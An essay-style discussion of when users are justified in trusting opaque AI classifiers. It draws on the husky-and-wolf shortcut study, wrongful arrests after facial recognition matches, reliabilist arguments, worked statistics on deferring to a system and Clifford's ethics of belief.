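Testing the program indoors might not expose the problem either. If 99 per cent of the indoor animals were dogs, the program would be right 99 per cent of the time, but so would a program that always answered "dog". The developers could have found the fault in their own test by looking separately at the 50 photographs of wolves without snow and dogs with it, all of which the program got wrong.

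Ordinary tests often miss such faults because the test images come from the same collection as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the two sets often contain the same misleading patterns, so average accuracy overestimates how well a classifier will do on images from other sources.

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of online discussions, where authors' names and message headers revealed the topic. It scored 94.0 per cent on test posts from the same collection, but only 57.3 per cent on religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words, a second version scored 88.6 per cent on the original test and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so anyone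 choosing between the two by their original test scores would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

### Whether explanations help users notice

The husky-and-wolf experiment in the same paper tested whether people could spot a shortcut with help. The researchers trained the spoiled classifier on just 20 images. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then gave students explanations showing which parts of each picture had most affected the result, and most of those who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it.

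The classifier and its reliability stayed the same throughout, and only the students' knowledge of it changed. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had noticed the snow. Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned the snow also suggested other patterns, so they only suspected that it mattered.

The experiment was small, and the same students answered the same questions twice. A second look at the pictures might have helped some of them even without an explanation, and a comparison group would have shown how much.

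*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which participants studied images along with a classifier's outputs, then had to predict its outputs themselves. Some saw explanations while studying. To check whether having something extra to look at made people more attentive, the researchers gave others explanations that carried no useful information. This second group was worse at predicting the classifier's outputs than people who had seen no explanation.

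A user who can't see inside an opaque system can't easily tell a good explanation of its output from a bad one. A doctor who sees a coloured patch over the lung may feel she now understands the output, but have a less accurate idea of it than before. However, the experiments measured how well people predicted a classifier's outputs, and someone might predict them well and still trust the classifier too much.

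Explanations can also help people change the system. In a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark the visual features used by an image classifier that seem irrelevant, so that the researchers can remove them. The snow would be an obvious candidate. A developer can do this, but the adopter and the doctor have to take the system as it is.

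### What a facial recognition match can support

Police officers have to make the same inference when they use facial recognition. The software turns the face in a picture into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for each photograph in a database, and lists the closest matches with a similarity score for each. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, nobody on the list is the culprit.

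The chance that a match is correct therefore depends on how often the culprit is in the database, as well as on the software's error rate. The error rate can vary greatly from one group of people to another. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* gives false positive rates for the system that British police use to search 19 million mugshots: 5.5 per cent for Black faces, 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white faces. (Such rates also depend on how high a score has to be before it counts as a match.)

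Suppose these are the rates at which the system produces a match when the person isn't in the database, that one suspect in ten is in it, and that the system finds 90 per cent of those. In 1,000 searches for each group, the system would produce 90 correct matches. It would also produce, on average, fewer than one false match for white suspects and 36 for Asian suspects, so a match for an Asian suspect would be right only about 71 per cent of the time. An officer who knew only the system's average performance would trust a match too much for some suspects and too little for others.

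### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and Dillon is now suing the city, the local sheriff and two officers. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sets out his case in unusual detail. It is one side's account, and many of its claims are made "upon information and belief", so they still need proof.

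According to the complaint, a police officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigating officer sent pictures from the footage to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through facial recognition software. In the notes, the investigator recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

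As the complaint points out, the 93 per cent score doesn't mean a 93 per cent chance that Dillon was the man in the picture. That chance depends partly on how many other people would have scored as highly. The sheriff's office had access to a Florida database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose the sergeant searched that database, and that the wrong person's photograph reaches 93 per cent once in a million comparisons. Then about 38 innocent people would have reached it. Even if the real culprit was in the database and scored as highly, the match alone would have given Dillon roughly a 1 in 40 chance of being him.

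The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the true figure could be much better or much worse, especially with a poor picture. The investigator had no figure. The complaint alleges that the sergeant's email didn't mention how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the pictures were, and didn't warn him that a match is only a lead. There is no sign that he asked. However, his department's written policy described results from the state database as "strictly investigative leads", so he had reason to know that a match didn't identify anyone.

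The investigator also had evidence that he could assess without understanding the software. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, which made Dillon an unlikely match because he lived 300 miles away. Dillon told him by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. This was fairly weak evidence in Dillon's favour, since the cameras could have missed his car or he could have borrowed another. The complaint alleges that the investigator left all of this out of his application for an arrest warrant.

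The application did include an identification by the manager. Another officer had shown her six photographs, and she had picked Dillon's and written that she was "100% percent sure". Her identification added very little to the software's match. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, and the other five photographs showed people who looked like Dillon. His photograph was therefore likely to be the closest to the man she remembered, even if he was innocent.

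Suppose there is a 1 in 40 chance that the suspect is guilty before the manager makes her choice, and that she would pick the real culprit 80 per cent of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10 per cent of the time, her choice would multiply the odds of guilt by eight and raise the chance to about 17 per cent. If she would pick an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time, her choice would raise it to only about 3 per cent, although she would be just as certain. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs.

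The investigator couldn't have known how the software arrived at 93 per cent, but he could have looked for independent evidence without knowing that. The complaint alleges that he never compared Dillon's scar with the footage, checked older footage for the regular customer's previous visits, or asked McDonald's for its mobile order records, though the man seemed to have ordered in advance. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

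### A match to the wrong photograph

In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps over a series of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that she spent nearly six months in custody, although part of that time also concerned unrelated probation violations. Her bank records then helped show that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds.

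Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the search. Their chief described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). That is much more cautious than "a 93% match". West Fargo police had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card, but the Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also covered the bank's security pictures. The photograph on a fake card needn't show the person using it, as the Fargo police chief at the time explains in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

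So even a perfect match would not have shown who took the money. The detectives needed to know which picture the search had used before asking how reliable it was, and West Fargo could have told them. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo denies its detective treated the match as a positive identification or did no further investigation. Reason describes him comparing the security video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs. If the woman in the video resembled the photograph on the card, that comparison would be weak evidence, like the manager's choice in Dillon's case, because the software had picked Lipps for her resemblance to the same photograph. Lipps says that she looks nothing like the woman. Her lawsuit also claims that an investigator in West Fargo reviewed the same lead and did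 not seek a warrant.

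## Deciding whether to rely on an output given without reasons

The detectives in Florida and North Dakota could have weighed a face match against other evidence, such as where the suspect lived. Many users have less evidence. A doctor may get the output "pneumonia" from an opaque classifier, without reasons, and know only how often the classifier has been right. Philosophers disagree about whether that record is a good enough reason to believe the output.

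### The case for trusting a track record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can be justified in believing an output given without reasons. They defend computational reliabilism, a theory first developed for computer simulations, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff can't follow its calculations, but they are justified in believing that a dose is right because the program is reliable.

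In the formal version of the theory, a system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if its earlier results came from an unreliable process that got lucky. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how reliable a system must be before a doctor can use it. Nobody should use a program on patients if it gets only 60 per cent of doses right, even though it might well do better than one that had just been lucky.

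Since the staff can't look inside the program, they need outward signs of its reliability. Durán and Jongsma take over four from the earlier theory:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the thing they are studying or is a by-product of how they built the model.
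- **A history of use.** People look at where similar systems have worked and where they have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results.

These checks can differ greatly in value. BCSE, the dog-or-wolf program, would have passed validation on its developers' own photographs, but a robustness test that swapped the backgrounds would have exposed the fault. A few weeks of use at a shelter with a lawn would also have exposed it, if someone had recorded the mistakes.

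A system's good record in one place may also be little evidence that it will be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a second program to explain the classifier's outputs, which many people would prefer, leaves the doctor with the same problem because that program is opaque too. It may show her a heat map of the lungs, but she needs some reason to believe that the map reflects what the classifier did. They still count transparency as a further sign of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

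### Justifying a system without explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also think that people can trust a system they can't explain. They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection. This motivating reason doesn't justify giving blood, since his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

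They argue that programs for explaining AI outputs are meant to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. A bank might use one such program, LIME, to explain to Steve why its system refused him a loan. LIME builds a simple model that also refuses Steve, and reports which facts about him that model relied on. It would build a different model for another applicant, because a simple model can approximate the bank's system for cases close to Steve's but not for all cases. In their view, Steve gets a rationalisation of the decision rather than its actual cause.

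This seems too dismissive. In the husky-and-wolf experiment, LIME produced the explanations that helped students notice the snow. A rough approximation can reveal a glaring fault, even if it is unreliable for subtle ones.

Babic and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. People trust drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding also doesn't always produce trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust this program, even though it is easy to understand.

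They conclude that a system deserves trust if it is reliable and justifiable. A system is justifiable if people can give an acceptable ethical defence of how its use distributes benefits and harms. Suppose a program ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. It puts 50 white patients, all over 50 and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all under 31 and in good health. Tom, who is Black and in 57th place, asks why. He wants a moral reason for the order, which is hard to think of, and a list of the variables that affected his rank wouldn't give him one.

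Justifiability matters most when a system's output determines who gets what. It matters less for a diagnosis, because a fair and well-meant classifier doesn't help a patient with pneumonia if it classifies him as healthy. The main justification for relying on a diagnostic output is the system's reliability.

Their comparison with appeal courts has a similar limit. An appeal judge reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and doesn't try to discover what really led to her decision. But an opaque classifier gives no reasons, so the hospital has to supply them, and for a single diagnosis it can offer little besides the classifier's test results.

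### Reliability that the user doesn't know about

The main point in dispute is whether a system's reliability can justify a user who knows nothing about it.

According to reliabilism in its general form, believing an output given without reasons can be justified if the system is reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the theory with a well-known example. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly believe that a bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so his belief isn't justified. The expert's belief is justified because her way of recognising birds is reliable, even though she couldn't say exactly how her brain recognised this one. Smart and colleagues compare her to a neural network trained on millions of pictures of birds. They think the network's reliability is enough to justify believing its output.

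The comparison leaves out the person who reads the output. She is more like a novice who hears a stranger call a bird a flycatcher. If the stranger is an expert, the novice's belief comes from a reliable source. But the novice was sensible to accept it only if he had some reason to think the stranger knew about birds.

Suppose two hospitals use the same pneumonia classifier, and it is correct for 90 per cent of patients at each. One hospital tested it on 1,000 of its own patients and gave the doctors the results. The other bought it after reading only a brochure. On the reliabilist view, doctors at both hospitals are equally justified in believing its outputs. But doctors at the second hospital would have believed a worthless classifier just as readily.

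A doctor needn't have tested the system or read the test results herself, just as she needn't have read the trials of paracetamol. It is enough that she has good reason to believe competent people tested the system on patients like hers. Durán and Jongsma's four signs make most sense as evidence of this kind. On this reading, their theory requires that the process be reliable and that somebody have grounds for thinking so, which makes it more demanding than general reliabilism and more plausible.

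Such grounds can go out of date. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which use polarised light to find water. This usually works, but oil polarises light far more than water does, so dragonflies sometimes land in pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues recommend checking periodically that a system still suits the population it serves. If a hospital buys a new scanner, or starts to see patients who are much less likely to have pneumonia, it can't simply keep relying on its old test results.

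### The luck objection

Babushkina holds that a correct belief based on a neural network's output is still largely luck. Part of her argument would apply to tested and untested systems alike. She says that a network measures how well new information fits a pattern in old information, and that truth is involved only when a person checks the output. A valid syllogism with true premises guarantees a true conclusion, but a network may classify the next animal incorrectly.

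Smart and colleagues describe a belief that is true by luck. Someone believes that his cousin is in town because he thinks he saw him walking about. The cousin is in town, but the man he saw was the cousin's twin, so what caused the belief had nothing to do with where the cousin was. BCSE's output for a dog on a lawn is correct in much the same way, because it is due to the lawn and not to the dog.

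Suppose the shelter staff who tested their classifier used dogs and wolves on both snow and grass, and found it right 98 per cent of the time for each of the four combinations. If a wolf had been standing on the lawn instead of the dog, the output would almost certainly have been different. The staff's belief that this animal is a dog now depends on its being a dog, so little luck is involved in their being right. This holds even though the classifier doesn't aim at truth. A thermometer doesn't either, and parents use one to find out that a child has a fever.

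The staff still depend on luck. About two outputs in a hundred are wrong, and the staff can't tell which. They also had to choose what to vary in their test, and may have missed something important. If they varied the background but took every picture by day, they have learned little about photographs taken at night. Babushkina's claim is therefore right about untested use, partly right about systems whose testers overlooked something important, and wrong about systems that have been tested well on the relevant kind of case.

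One way to follow her advice to check the truth by other means is to confirm every output separately, but the program saves no work if the adopter has to call a vet about every animal. The other way is to compare a sample of outputs with the truth and then rely on the system for similar cases. The shelter staff did this, and it addresses most of her worry with much less work.

### When the user and the system disagree

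Suppose a doctor and a classifier both judge whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia. The doctor writes down her answer before she sees the classifier's, and the hospital later finds out who was right. Both are right in 74 cases, only the classifier in 16, only the doctor in 6, and neither in 4. In total, the classifier is right in 90 cases and the doctor in 80.

They agree in 78 cases, and their shared answer is correct in 74 of them, or 95 per cent. They disagree in 22, and the system is right in 16 of those, or 73 per cent. When they disagree, the system's accuracy varies with the quality of the image.

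| | Clear images | Poor images | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| **Doctor right** | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The hospital couldn't have worked this out from the two accuracy figures, 90 cases right for the system and 80 for the doctor. If the system made mistakes only in cases that the doctor also got wrong, she would never be right when they disagreed. If they were never both wrong about the same case, she would be right in 10 of 30 disagreements. To know whether she should ever overrule the system, the hospital has to compare their answers case by case.

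In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra suggests that doctors can learn from philosophers' work on disagreements between people. Much of that work concerns epistemic peers, who are equally likely to be right on the same evidence. On the equal weight view, peers who disagree should average their estimates. If one doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of disease and her peer thinks 70, both should move to 50. On the steadfast view, each may reasonably keep her own opinion. On intermediate views, the answer depends on how strong the original evidence was. Disagreement with an epistemic superior is supposed to be simpler, because one should defer.

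In the example, the system is more accurate than the doctor overall, but perhaps not when the image is poor. What she should do therefore depends on which cases she compares. The next table shows how many of the 100 cases she would get right under different policies for handling disagreements.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 80 |
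| Tosses a coin | 85 on average |
| Follows the system | 90 |
| Follows the system on clear images and herself on poor ones | 92 |
| Somehow always picks whichever answer is right | 96 |

She can reach 92 only if somebody has sorted the record by image quality and told her the result. If nobody has, her best policy, given her evidence, is to follow the system every time. This is reasonable, but on poor images she will be wrong more often than if she had relied on her own judgment. The information that would have helped her is in the hospital's files.

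She should also be careful with numbers this small. If image quality had no bearing on who was right, there would be about a 1 in 90 chance that five or more of her six successes would fall among the eight poor images. So the system probably has more trouble with poor images. (This would be weaker evidence if someone had tried dozens of ways of sorting the cases before finding one that worked.) But it doesn't follow that she is better than the system on such images, since a fair coin tossed eight times gives five or more heads over a third of the time.

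### How far to defer

A stronger view of deference is that a superior system's output should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them. The table gives this view some support. If the doctor makes exceptions, she risks ending up closer to the coin-tosser's 85 than to 90. Overruling the system when she feels sure will help only if she tends to feel sure in the cases the system gets wrong.

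But replacing all her reasons would discard evidence the system never had. Mishra points out that a program that looks for lung cancer may have only a scan, while the doctor also knows the patient's habits and family history. He suggests that she first form an opinion from the scan alone, compare it with the output, and then add the other evidence. This is a sensible limit on deference. The software that matched Robert Dillon's face had no information about where he lived, so even an officer who trusted it completely about faces had no reason to ignore the 300 miles.

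Deferring completely to the system would also make its faults harder to find. The hospital learned about the poor images only because the doctor had written down her own answers.

Before a hospital defers to a system because it is said to outperform clinicians, it should ask how that was established. Mishra summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of medical imaging. In 25 studies that tested systems on data from outside their training sample, the systems detected 88.6 per cent of cases of disease on average, and clinicians 79.4 per cent. In the studies that tested both on the same sample, the averages were 85.7 and 79.4 per cent. When only the best system and the best human result from each study were counted, the averages were 87 and 86.4 per cent. These figures are old, and newer systems may do better. But the gap shrank as the comparison became fairer, so a hospital should also ask how a system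 on sale today was compared with clinicians.

A doctor who has good reason to believe an output may still have good reason not to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who accept the system's estimate of the risk can still disagree about which response is safer. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

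The same can happen in the pneumonia example. Suppose the doctor thinks that a patient has pneumonia and the system's output is that he doesn't. If the record is the same for disagreements in both directions, she has a 27 per cent chance of being right. If missing pneumonia does 100 units of harm and giving unnecessary antibiotics does 5, the expected harm is 27 units if she leaves him untreated and less than 4 if she treats him. She should therefore treat him for pneumonia, even though she should believe that he probably doesn't have it.

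### The argument for reason-giving explanations

Supporters of explainable AI can argue that a track record isn't enough because of the epistemic condition. Imagine a nurse in an emergency department whose classifier sorts patients into "urgent" and "can wait". It has labelled one man "can wait" because of his address, since few people from his district were admitted in the past. The nurse follows the output without knowing this. The argument goes as follows:

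1. A person is directly responsible for doing something only if she is in a position to know that she is doing it. The nurse knows that she is making the man wait. She doesn't know that she is making him wait because of where he lives.
2. Without an explanation of the output, she has no way of knowing this.
3. If she disagrees with an output, she can't tell whether she has missed something or the system has made a mistake. Whichever answer she chooses, her choice is arbitrary.
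4. If she agrees with an output, it is pointless, because she would have done the same without it.
5. An explanation that gave the reasons behind the output would let her compare them with her own. She might find that the system had the man's age wrong, or that it gave weight to something irrelevant, such as his address.
6. So if she is to be responsible for these decisions, she needs explanations that give reasons.

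The third and fourth steps are false if the nurse has a good track record to rely on. Suppose her record looks like the doctor's. When she and the system disagree, she knows it is right in 16 cases out of 22, so following it isn't arbitrary. She knows she is taking roughly a one in four chance of being wrong, and she can be responsible for taking it. When they agree, the chance that her answer is correct rises from 80 to 95 per cent, which may be enough for her to decide against another test. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which few of them fully understand.

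The first two steps are easier to defend, because a system can have a good overall record and still rely on a bad reason. Suppose that the system is right about 90 of the nurse's 100 patients, and that 6 of its 10 mistakes concern the 10 patients from the man's district. It is then right about 86 of the other 90 patients but only 4 of these 10. The nurse would see only the overall 90 per cent, so she would not know that by following the system she was treating people from one district much worse than everybody else.

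The hospital could discover this without an explanation by breaking down the record by district, but somebody would have to think of doing so. An explanation that mentioned the address might give them the idea. Records and explanations can reveal different faults, so it makes sense to want both.

The fifth step assumes that the explanation is accurate. If the explanation had mentioned the man's normal temperature and left out his address, the nurse would have been better off with just the record.

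### What users owe to the people affected

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify a belief, but deny that it can morally justify a decision about another person. Their example is a prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of a risk score. He can't argue with the model or tell it about extenuating circumstances. At best, the score reflects how often people in a large group were rearrested, and it doesn't show why this man is likely to be rearrested. They say people must be able to contest such a decision and hold someone accountable for it. They propose putting a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the output.

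This is a good objection to deciding by score alone, but opacity is only part of the problem. A simple points system printed on a card would also leave out any circumstances it had no box for. Conversely, a court can use an opaque system and still listen to the prisoner. He needs to know what information about him went into the score, so that he can correct mistakes. The judge needs to know how often the score is wrong for people like the prisoner, and has to be willing to set it aside. None of this requires tracing how the system calculated the score.

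The objection does count against complete deference, however. If the judge always follows the score, nothing the prisoner says can affect the decision, and slightly more accurate predictions might not justify that.

Babic and colleagues leave open when people should have a right to a justification. They think such a right would make little sense for every trade by an automated financial system, but that the case for it is strong when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification and get one.

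### Over-reliance and needless overriding

People over-rely on an automated system when they follow it against good evidence that it is wrong (psychologists call this automation bias), and under-rely on it when they override it without good reason. Mishra lists misplaced trust, heavy workloads and difficulty in dealing with risk among the causes. Accuracy doesn't prevent these mistakes. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, is highly accurate according to Durán and Jongsma, but they cite studies that found it had a bad influence on judges' decisions.

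Mishra notes that almost all studies of medical AI measure how well the system performs, not how well a doctor performs when using it. To measure the doctor's performance, a hospital has to record her first answer, the system's output, her final answer and the correct answer. Suppose it does this for the 22 disagreements in the pneumonia example, and she handles them as follows.

| | She followed the system | She kept her own answer |
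|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 11 | 5 |
| **Doctor right** | 4 | 2 |

Including the 74 cases in which both were right from the start, she ends up with 87 correct answers. The hospital may be pleased that this is more than the 80 she would have got alone, but it is fewer than the 90 she would have got by always following the system. She gave up a correct answer four times and overrode a correct output five times.

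Not all of these nine errors were unreasonable. Suppose that one of the four correct answers she gave up concerned a clear image and the other three concerned poor images. The system is right in 13 out of 14 disagreements about clear images, so she was sensible to follow it on the clear image and had bad luck. On the poor images, she had some reason to trust herself only if she knew the record for such images. If she didn't know it, she did not over-rely on the system, even though everything else about the three cases was the same.

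The five overrides need the same treatment. Suppose that four of them concerned clear images. If she knew how rarely she was right when overriding the system on clear images, she would need a special reason to keep her own answer, such as a blood test that the system hadn't taken into account. Without such a reason, she was overriding the system needlessly.

General advice would not help her much. If the hospital told her to trust the system more, she might stop overriding it on clear images but abandon more of her own correct answers on poor ones. If it told her to be more sceptical, the reverse might happen. She needs to know that her own judgment is worth more on poor images, and the hospital can tell her that only if it has kept the record.

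## Deciding how much to find out before acting

The doctor who doesn't know that the classifier does badly on poor-quality X-rays could ask her hospital to go through its records. That takes time, and she could always find out more, so she needs some idea of when she knows enough to act.

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have told him that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that builders are honest. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

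Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He thinks the man's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was safe. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty, only not found out, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief.

The ship's earlier voyages gave the shipowner some evidence that it was seaworthy, much as a good record is some evidence that a classifier is reliable. But the ship was newer then, and an overhaul would have given him far better evidence of its present condition.

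Clifford's shipowner had doubts and suppressed them, but many people who rely on a classifier never have any. Clifford's other example fits them better. Agitators on an island accuse their neighbours of stealing children, and a commission finds the neighbours innocent. The agitators were sincere, but they could easily have found the evidence of innocence if they had looked for it fairly.

Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. If somebody is too busy to study a question, he says, "he should have no time to believe". Clifford allows two things that make this demanding rule easier to live by. People may act on probabilities without believing anything outright, and sometimes have a duty to. They may also take a chemist's word about how to make a substance, because his training encourages honesty and care, and because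 other chemists question and verify such results. The sellers of BCSE, the dog-or-wolf program, have no such authority if nobody independent has tested it.

Clifford's essay caused a controversy. Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876* mentions sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold and a thoughtful reply from William James twenty years later. James pointed out that waiting for more evidence has risks too, since one may miss a truth. Clifford says little about how to weigh those risks or how much evidence is enough for a particular decision.

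### What the user owes, and to whom

Babushkina proposes a duty specific to people who decide with the help of AI, which is to evaluate the system's output as a reason for action. The adopter must ask whether "85% dog" is a good reason to take the animal home. To defend the decision, they must be able to say why they thought the animal was a dog and why BCSE was worth believing, not just that they thought so.

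She gives three grounds for the duty. It is a moral duty because it helps people avoid doing harm. It is a requirement of rationality because anyone who skips the evaluation is deciding by faith, emotion or luck. It is also an epistemic duty, one that concerns a person's grounds for belief and includes taking reasonable precautions against being deceived.

Babushkina leaves open to whom the user owes this duty. It could be everyone vulnerable to the decision, such as the adopter's children and the animal, which might be put to death if it turned out to be a wolf. On a Kantian view, it would be everyone who matters morally. On a view she takes from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, it would be the adopter, because all moral duties are ultimately duties to oneself. The answer matters in practice because, if the adopter owes the duty to the people at risk, an adult in the household could perhaps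 agree to take the chance, but a small child couldn't.

A reviewer asked Babushkina where the duty stops, given that habits and social conventions also shape our decisions. She replied that AI takes over parts of decision-making in ways that nothing did before. Her reply may explain why AI needs evaluating, but it doesn't explain how much evaluation is enough.

In *The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence* (1998), Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argue that people have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about anything they believe without being certain of it. Since an adopter can hardly ever be certain, the duty would hardly ever end. But it is only an epistemic duty, and other demands on the adopter's time can take priority over it.

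In *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014), Holly Smith examines the moral duty to gather information before acting. If people ought to do whatever has the best expected consequences, the duty is easy to explain, because someone who investigates first will usually choose better. It is harder to explain on theories made up of duties, such as not harming the innocent, that depend on the person's own beliefs. On such a theory, investigating seems to gain nothing, because an adopter can do what is right by their own beliefs whether or not they investigate BCSE first. Smith thinks this is a fatal flaw in such theories.

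### What a check is worth

Expected consequences also indicate roughly how much checking is enough. Suppose that adopting a dog is worth 10 to the adopter, adopting a wolf is worth −100 and declining is worth 0. A vet will identify the animal with certainty for a fee worth 2. Suppose also that somebody has compared BCSE's scores with the true species and found that "85% dog" means an 85 per cent chance of a dog.

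Adopting without checking is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. An adopter who calls the vet will adopt if the animal is a dog and decline if it is a wolf, which is worth 0.85 × 10 − 2, or 6.5. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

| Chance that the animal is a dog | Adopt unchecked | Decline | Call the vet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −83.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −45 | 0 | 3 |
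| 85% | −6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 0 | 7.9 |

Adopting the animal without a check is better than declining only if the chance that it is a dog is above about 91 per cent. Calling the vet is the best choice when that chance is between 20 and 98 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the animal is so likely to be a wolf that the check isn't worth the fee. Above 98 per cent, the fee is more than the expected loss from adopting without a check.

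A check has value only if its result could change the decision. At 85 per cent, an adopter without a vet should decline, so the vet is useful because the adopter can then accept some dogs they would otherwise have turned away. That benefit is worth 8.5, which is the most the adopter should pay for the check. An adopter who will take the animal whatever the vet says should not pay for one.

Most checks are imperfect. Suppose a neighbour who has seen the animal correctly identifies 90 per cent of dogs and 90 per cent of wolves. If the neighbour says "dog", the chance that the animal is a dog rises from 85 to 98 per cent. Adopting only if the neighbour says "dog" is worth 6.15 before any fee, so even this check is well worth making.

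But that holds only if the neighbour's mistakes are unrelated to BCSE's. Suppose the adopter instead buys a second program that is also said to be right nine times in ten but, like BCSE, relies on the snow. It will give the same answer as BCSE every time. The adopter will think the chance of a dog is now 98 per cent and take the animal home, but the chance is still 85 per cent and adopting is still worth −6.5.

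The adopter doesn't know that "85% dog" means an 85 per cent chance of a dog. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that BCSE works on this sort of photograph. If it works, the animal is 99 per cent likely to be a dog, and if it doesn't, the chance is 50 per cent. The chance of a dog is then about 89 per cent, and adopting the output without checking it is worth about −1.9, though it would be a good bet if BCSE were certain to work.

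The adopter could ask the sellers which photographs they tested to try to settle that doubt. Suppose asking takes effort worth 1 and always gets an honest, conclusive answer. For a single animal, going straight to the vet is slightly better than asking first (6.9 against 6.7). For a shelter with 100 such animals, sending them all to the vet is worth 692, while asking the sellers once and sending the animals to the vet only if BCSE doesn't work is worth 771. An organisation that uses a system many times therefore has much more reason to test it than someone who uses it once.

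### When the user is too confident

These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities used in them. Suppose an adopter believes the advertisement and is 99 per cent sure that the animal is a dog, when the evidence supports only 85 per cent. By the adopter's estimate, adopting is worth 8.9 without the vet and 7.9 with the vet, so the vet looks like a waste of money. At the 85 per cent the evidence supports, skipping the vet lowers the expected value from 6.5 to −6.5.

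The people who most need to check therefore see the least reason to, and calculating more carefully whether checking is worthwhile won't help them. Should the duty to check depend on the user's confidence or on their evidence?

If the duty to check depended on a person's confidence, the shipowner would have been free of it as soon as he had convinced himself that his ship was safe. The argument for tying the duty to confidence is that people have to act on the views they have, and it seems odd to demand that someone carry out a check that looks pointless to them.

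Clifford has a good answer to the worry about fairness. He imagines the shipowner saying that he is perfectly certain the ship is sound but still feels he ought to have her examined. Even a man who cannot help believing something can choose what to do. Likewise, an adopter can call the vet without feeling any doubt. So the duty to check should depend on the evidence, as the prospective view would suggest. An advertisement that doesn't mention which photographs the program works on is poor evidence for the 99 per cent figure.

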